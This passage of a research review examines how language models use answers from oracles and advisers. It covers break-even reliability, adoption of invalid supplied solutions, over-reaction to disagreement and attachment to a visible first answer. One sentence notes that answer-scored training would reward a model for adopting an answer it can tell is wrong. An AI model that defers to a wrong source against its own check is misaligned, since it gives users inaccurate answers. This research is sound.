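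How useful an oracle is also depends on the model's own ability. Suppose the model is right with probability G on its own, P⁺ after seeing a right answer and P⁻ after seeing a wrong one. With an oracle that is right with probability r, its accuracy is rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. Setting this equal to G gives the reliability at which consulting the oracle breaks even:

r = (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻).

The table gives an invented example.

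| Buildings | Accuracy alone | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 86% |

An oracle that is right 80% of the time raises accuracy on unfamiliar buildings from 30% to 80% but lowers it on familiar ones from 90% to 86%. A rule based only on the oracle's reliability must treat both kinds of building the same way, so it loses accuracy on one of them.

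In all nine models, the reliability a source needed for its answers to improve accuracy rose from about zero to at least 95% as the problems became easier for the model. On problems that models almost never solved alone, even a wrong answer that was nearly correct raised the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. However, always consulting a source that was right 80% of the time and whose errors were near misses caused only a modest loss, reducing accuracy by at most 0.095 compared with the best rule. Never consulting it reduced accuracy by between 0.18 and 0.35.

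By Good's theorem, an ideal Bayesian wouldn't expect to lose accuracy by reading a free answer. The losses on easy problems therefore come from how the models used the answers. This fits with ClashEval, in which models often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from a document.

### Adopting answers the model had rejected

The logic puzzles give the clearest evidence of misuse. Each puzzle lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and the model must find values that satisfy all of them. Checking a proposed solution takes only a quick pass through the list, even when finding one is hard. When the prompt supplied values that broke at least one condition, the twelve models adopted them 93% to 100% of the time.

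Kawada and Kellis also asked the models, in separate trials, to judge the same values with room to work through them. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the invalid values. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them, though it adopted every one in the other trials. Trust in the source cannot justify adopting these values, because values that break a condition are wrong whoever supplies them.

Models may not run the check unless asked. On the physics and biology problems, they could write up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning before using a supplied answer, but ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33. Gemma-4-31B reasoned more. On circuit and gene-sequence problems, it adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer immediately, 45% when it reasoned briefly, and 21% when it reasoned at length.

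Kawada and Kellis could read with 84% accuracy from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B whether an arithmetic answer passed the last-digit check, but artificially changing that signal barely changed the model's decision. The same intervention did change the decisions of Gemma-4-E4B.

Answer-scored training would reward this behaviour, because the altered answer is the target even when the model can tell that it is wrong.

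### Advice of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the two-option case in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city and recorded its confidence. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the other one, and asked for a final choice. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy.

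Most of the results are for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The other models tested were Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models.

In the main comparison, Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer. After opposing advice, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. After supporting advice, it changed its confidence 1.095 times as much, close to the correct amount.

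The experiment also measured the threshold for switching. With two options, a model should switch to the adviser's answer when its confidence, q, is below the adviser's accuracy, 1 − ε. The last column below gives the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Correct threshold | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
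| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model had a fairly sharp confidence threshold that rose with the adviser's accuracy, as it should, but the threshold was much too high. Even advice no better than a coin toss usually changed the model's answer when its confidence was below 77%. Kim and colleagues' biography models, by contrast, showed a gradual rise where the rule predicts a sharp switch.

The model changed its mind less often when it could see its first answer. Across all types of advice, it did so 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information, yet its confidence rose well above the ideal, even when the adviser's answer was hidden. The model wasn't just copying what it saw, because it usually corrected the error when researchers replaced its visible first answer with a wrong one in a simple task.

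The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model. The tested model changed that answer about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight and also tended to keep its own answer when that answer was visible. o1-preview also tended to keep its answer, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. The DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice.

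*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) provides newer evidence that models are attached to their first answer. It found that six recent open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two models can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence should change it. Starting from a uniform prior, the best estimate of a coin's probability of heads is 50% whether it has landed heads once in two tosses or 20 times in 40. One more head raises the estimate to 60% in the first case but only to about 51% in the second.

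Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, held a belief. They gave each model evidence about a coin, then 16 new tosses. They estimated how strongly its answer depended on the old evidence (a) and on the new tosses (S). The old belief then carries as much weight as 16 × a/S tosses. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, a is four times S, so the belief carries the weight of 64 tosses.

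The models received the 64 tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary, such as "32 heads in 64 tosses". Both forms contain the same information about the coin, so each should be worth 64 tosses. When the models answered without written reasoning, the record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. For the largest model, the same summary was worth 9 tosses when the question asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses and 25 when it asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

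Even when the record and the summary led a model to nearly the same estimate, its later answers could differ. Li and colleagues matched cases in which the two estimates agreed to within two percentage points, then added the same 16 tosses to both. The estimates moved apart in five of the six models tested. In four of those five, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In the fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far.

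Written reasoning largely solved the problem. Three of the models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave both the record and the summary the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Their answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Li and colleagues conclude that these models reconstruct the strength of a belief from the text each time rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it.

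Two leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, were also close to 64 for both forms of evidence. Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, so its result doesn't show whether it could get this close without reasoning. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the record.

This matters if a model has to judge an oracle from its track record. Suppose a log shows that the oracle was right in 60 of 64 past queries, and the oracle then gives four wrong answers in a row. If the model treats the log as 64 observations, its estimate of the oracle's accuracy falls from 94% to 88%. If it treats the log as only 9 observations, the estimate falls to 65%, and if it treats the log as 151, the estimate falls to 91%. A model that is 80% sure of its own plan should still follow the oracle at 88% or 91%, but would stop at 65%. Writing out the counts before deciding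 may be an easy way to avoid this mistake.

### Yielding to advice and clinging to a first answer

A model can both overreact to outside disagreement and cling to its first answer when it can see that answer. When Gemma 3 12B received opposing advice, its final confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 below the Bayes-optimal level if that answer was hidden and 0.086 above it if the answer was visible. The second deviation is small because two large errors happen to offset each other.

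The stronger reaction to disagreement than to agreement may not need a separate explanation. Suppose a model gives its prior log odds a weight of 0.43, which is inside the range that Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic, and adds the correct log odds for the advice plus an extra 0.5 in the advice's favour. Its switching thresholds for advice of 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy would be about 76%, 89% and 96%, close to those in the table. If it was 70% sure and heard advice of 80% accuracy, its confidence would fall 1.6 times too far after disagreement but rise by almost exactly the right amount after agreement. This is because underweighting the prior lowers its confidence in its answer, and the extra 0.5 offsets that loss when the advice agrees but adds to it when the advice disagrees. But this formula has two constants fitted to three numbers, so the fit shows only that the two sets of results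 are compatible.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that their small reasoning models gave the prior a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, which is close to ideal, and that the error was almost entirely an unjustified push towards the hint. The results may differ because of how the prior was measured. Guo and colleagues estimated it from hundreds of complete attempts with reasoning, whereas Kawada and Kellis read it from the probability of an immediate answer. Models may underweight an immediate answer but not one they reached by reasoning. In both studies, the models moved too far towards sources that deserved little or no trust.

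The order in which a model plans and queries an oracle could therefore matter a great deal. If the heating model writes down a plan before asking, it may keep the plan despite a correct objection, and if it asks before committing to a plan, it may drop a good one because of a poor answer. Trainers who test only one order could conclude that the model gives the oracle too little weight, or too much, when it does both depending on the order. They could also try presenting the model's earlier plan as another system's proposal, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models stopped favoring their first answer when it was presented this way.
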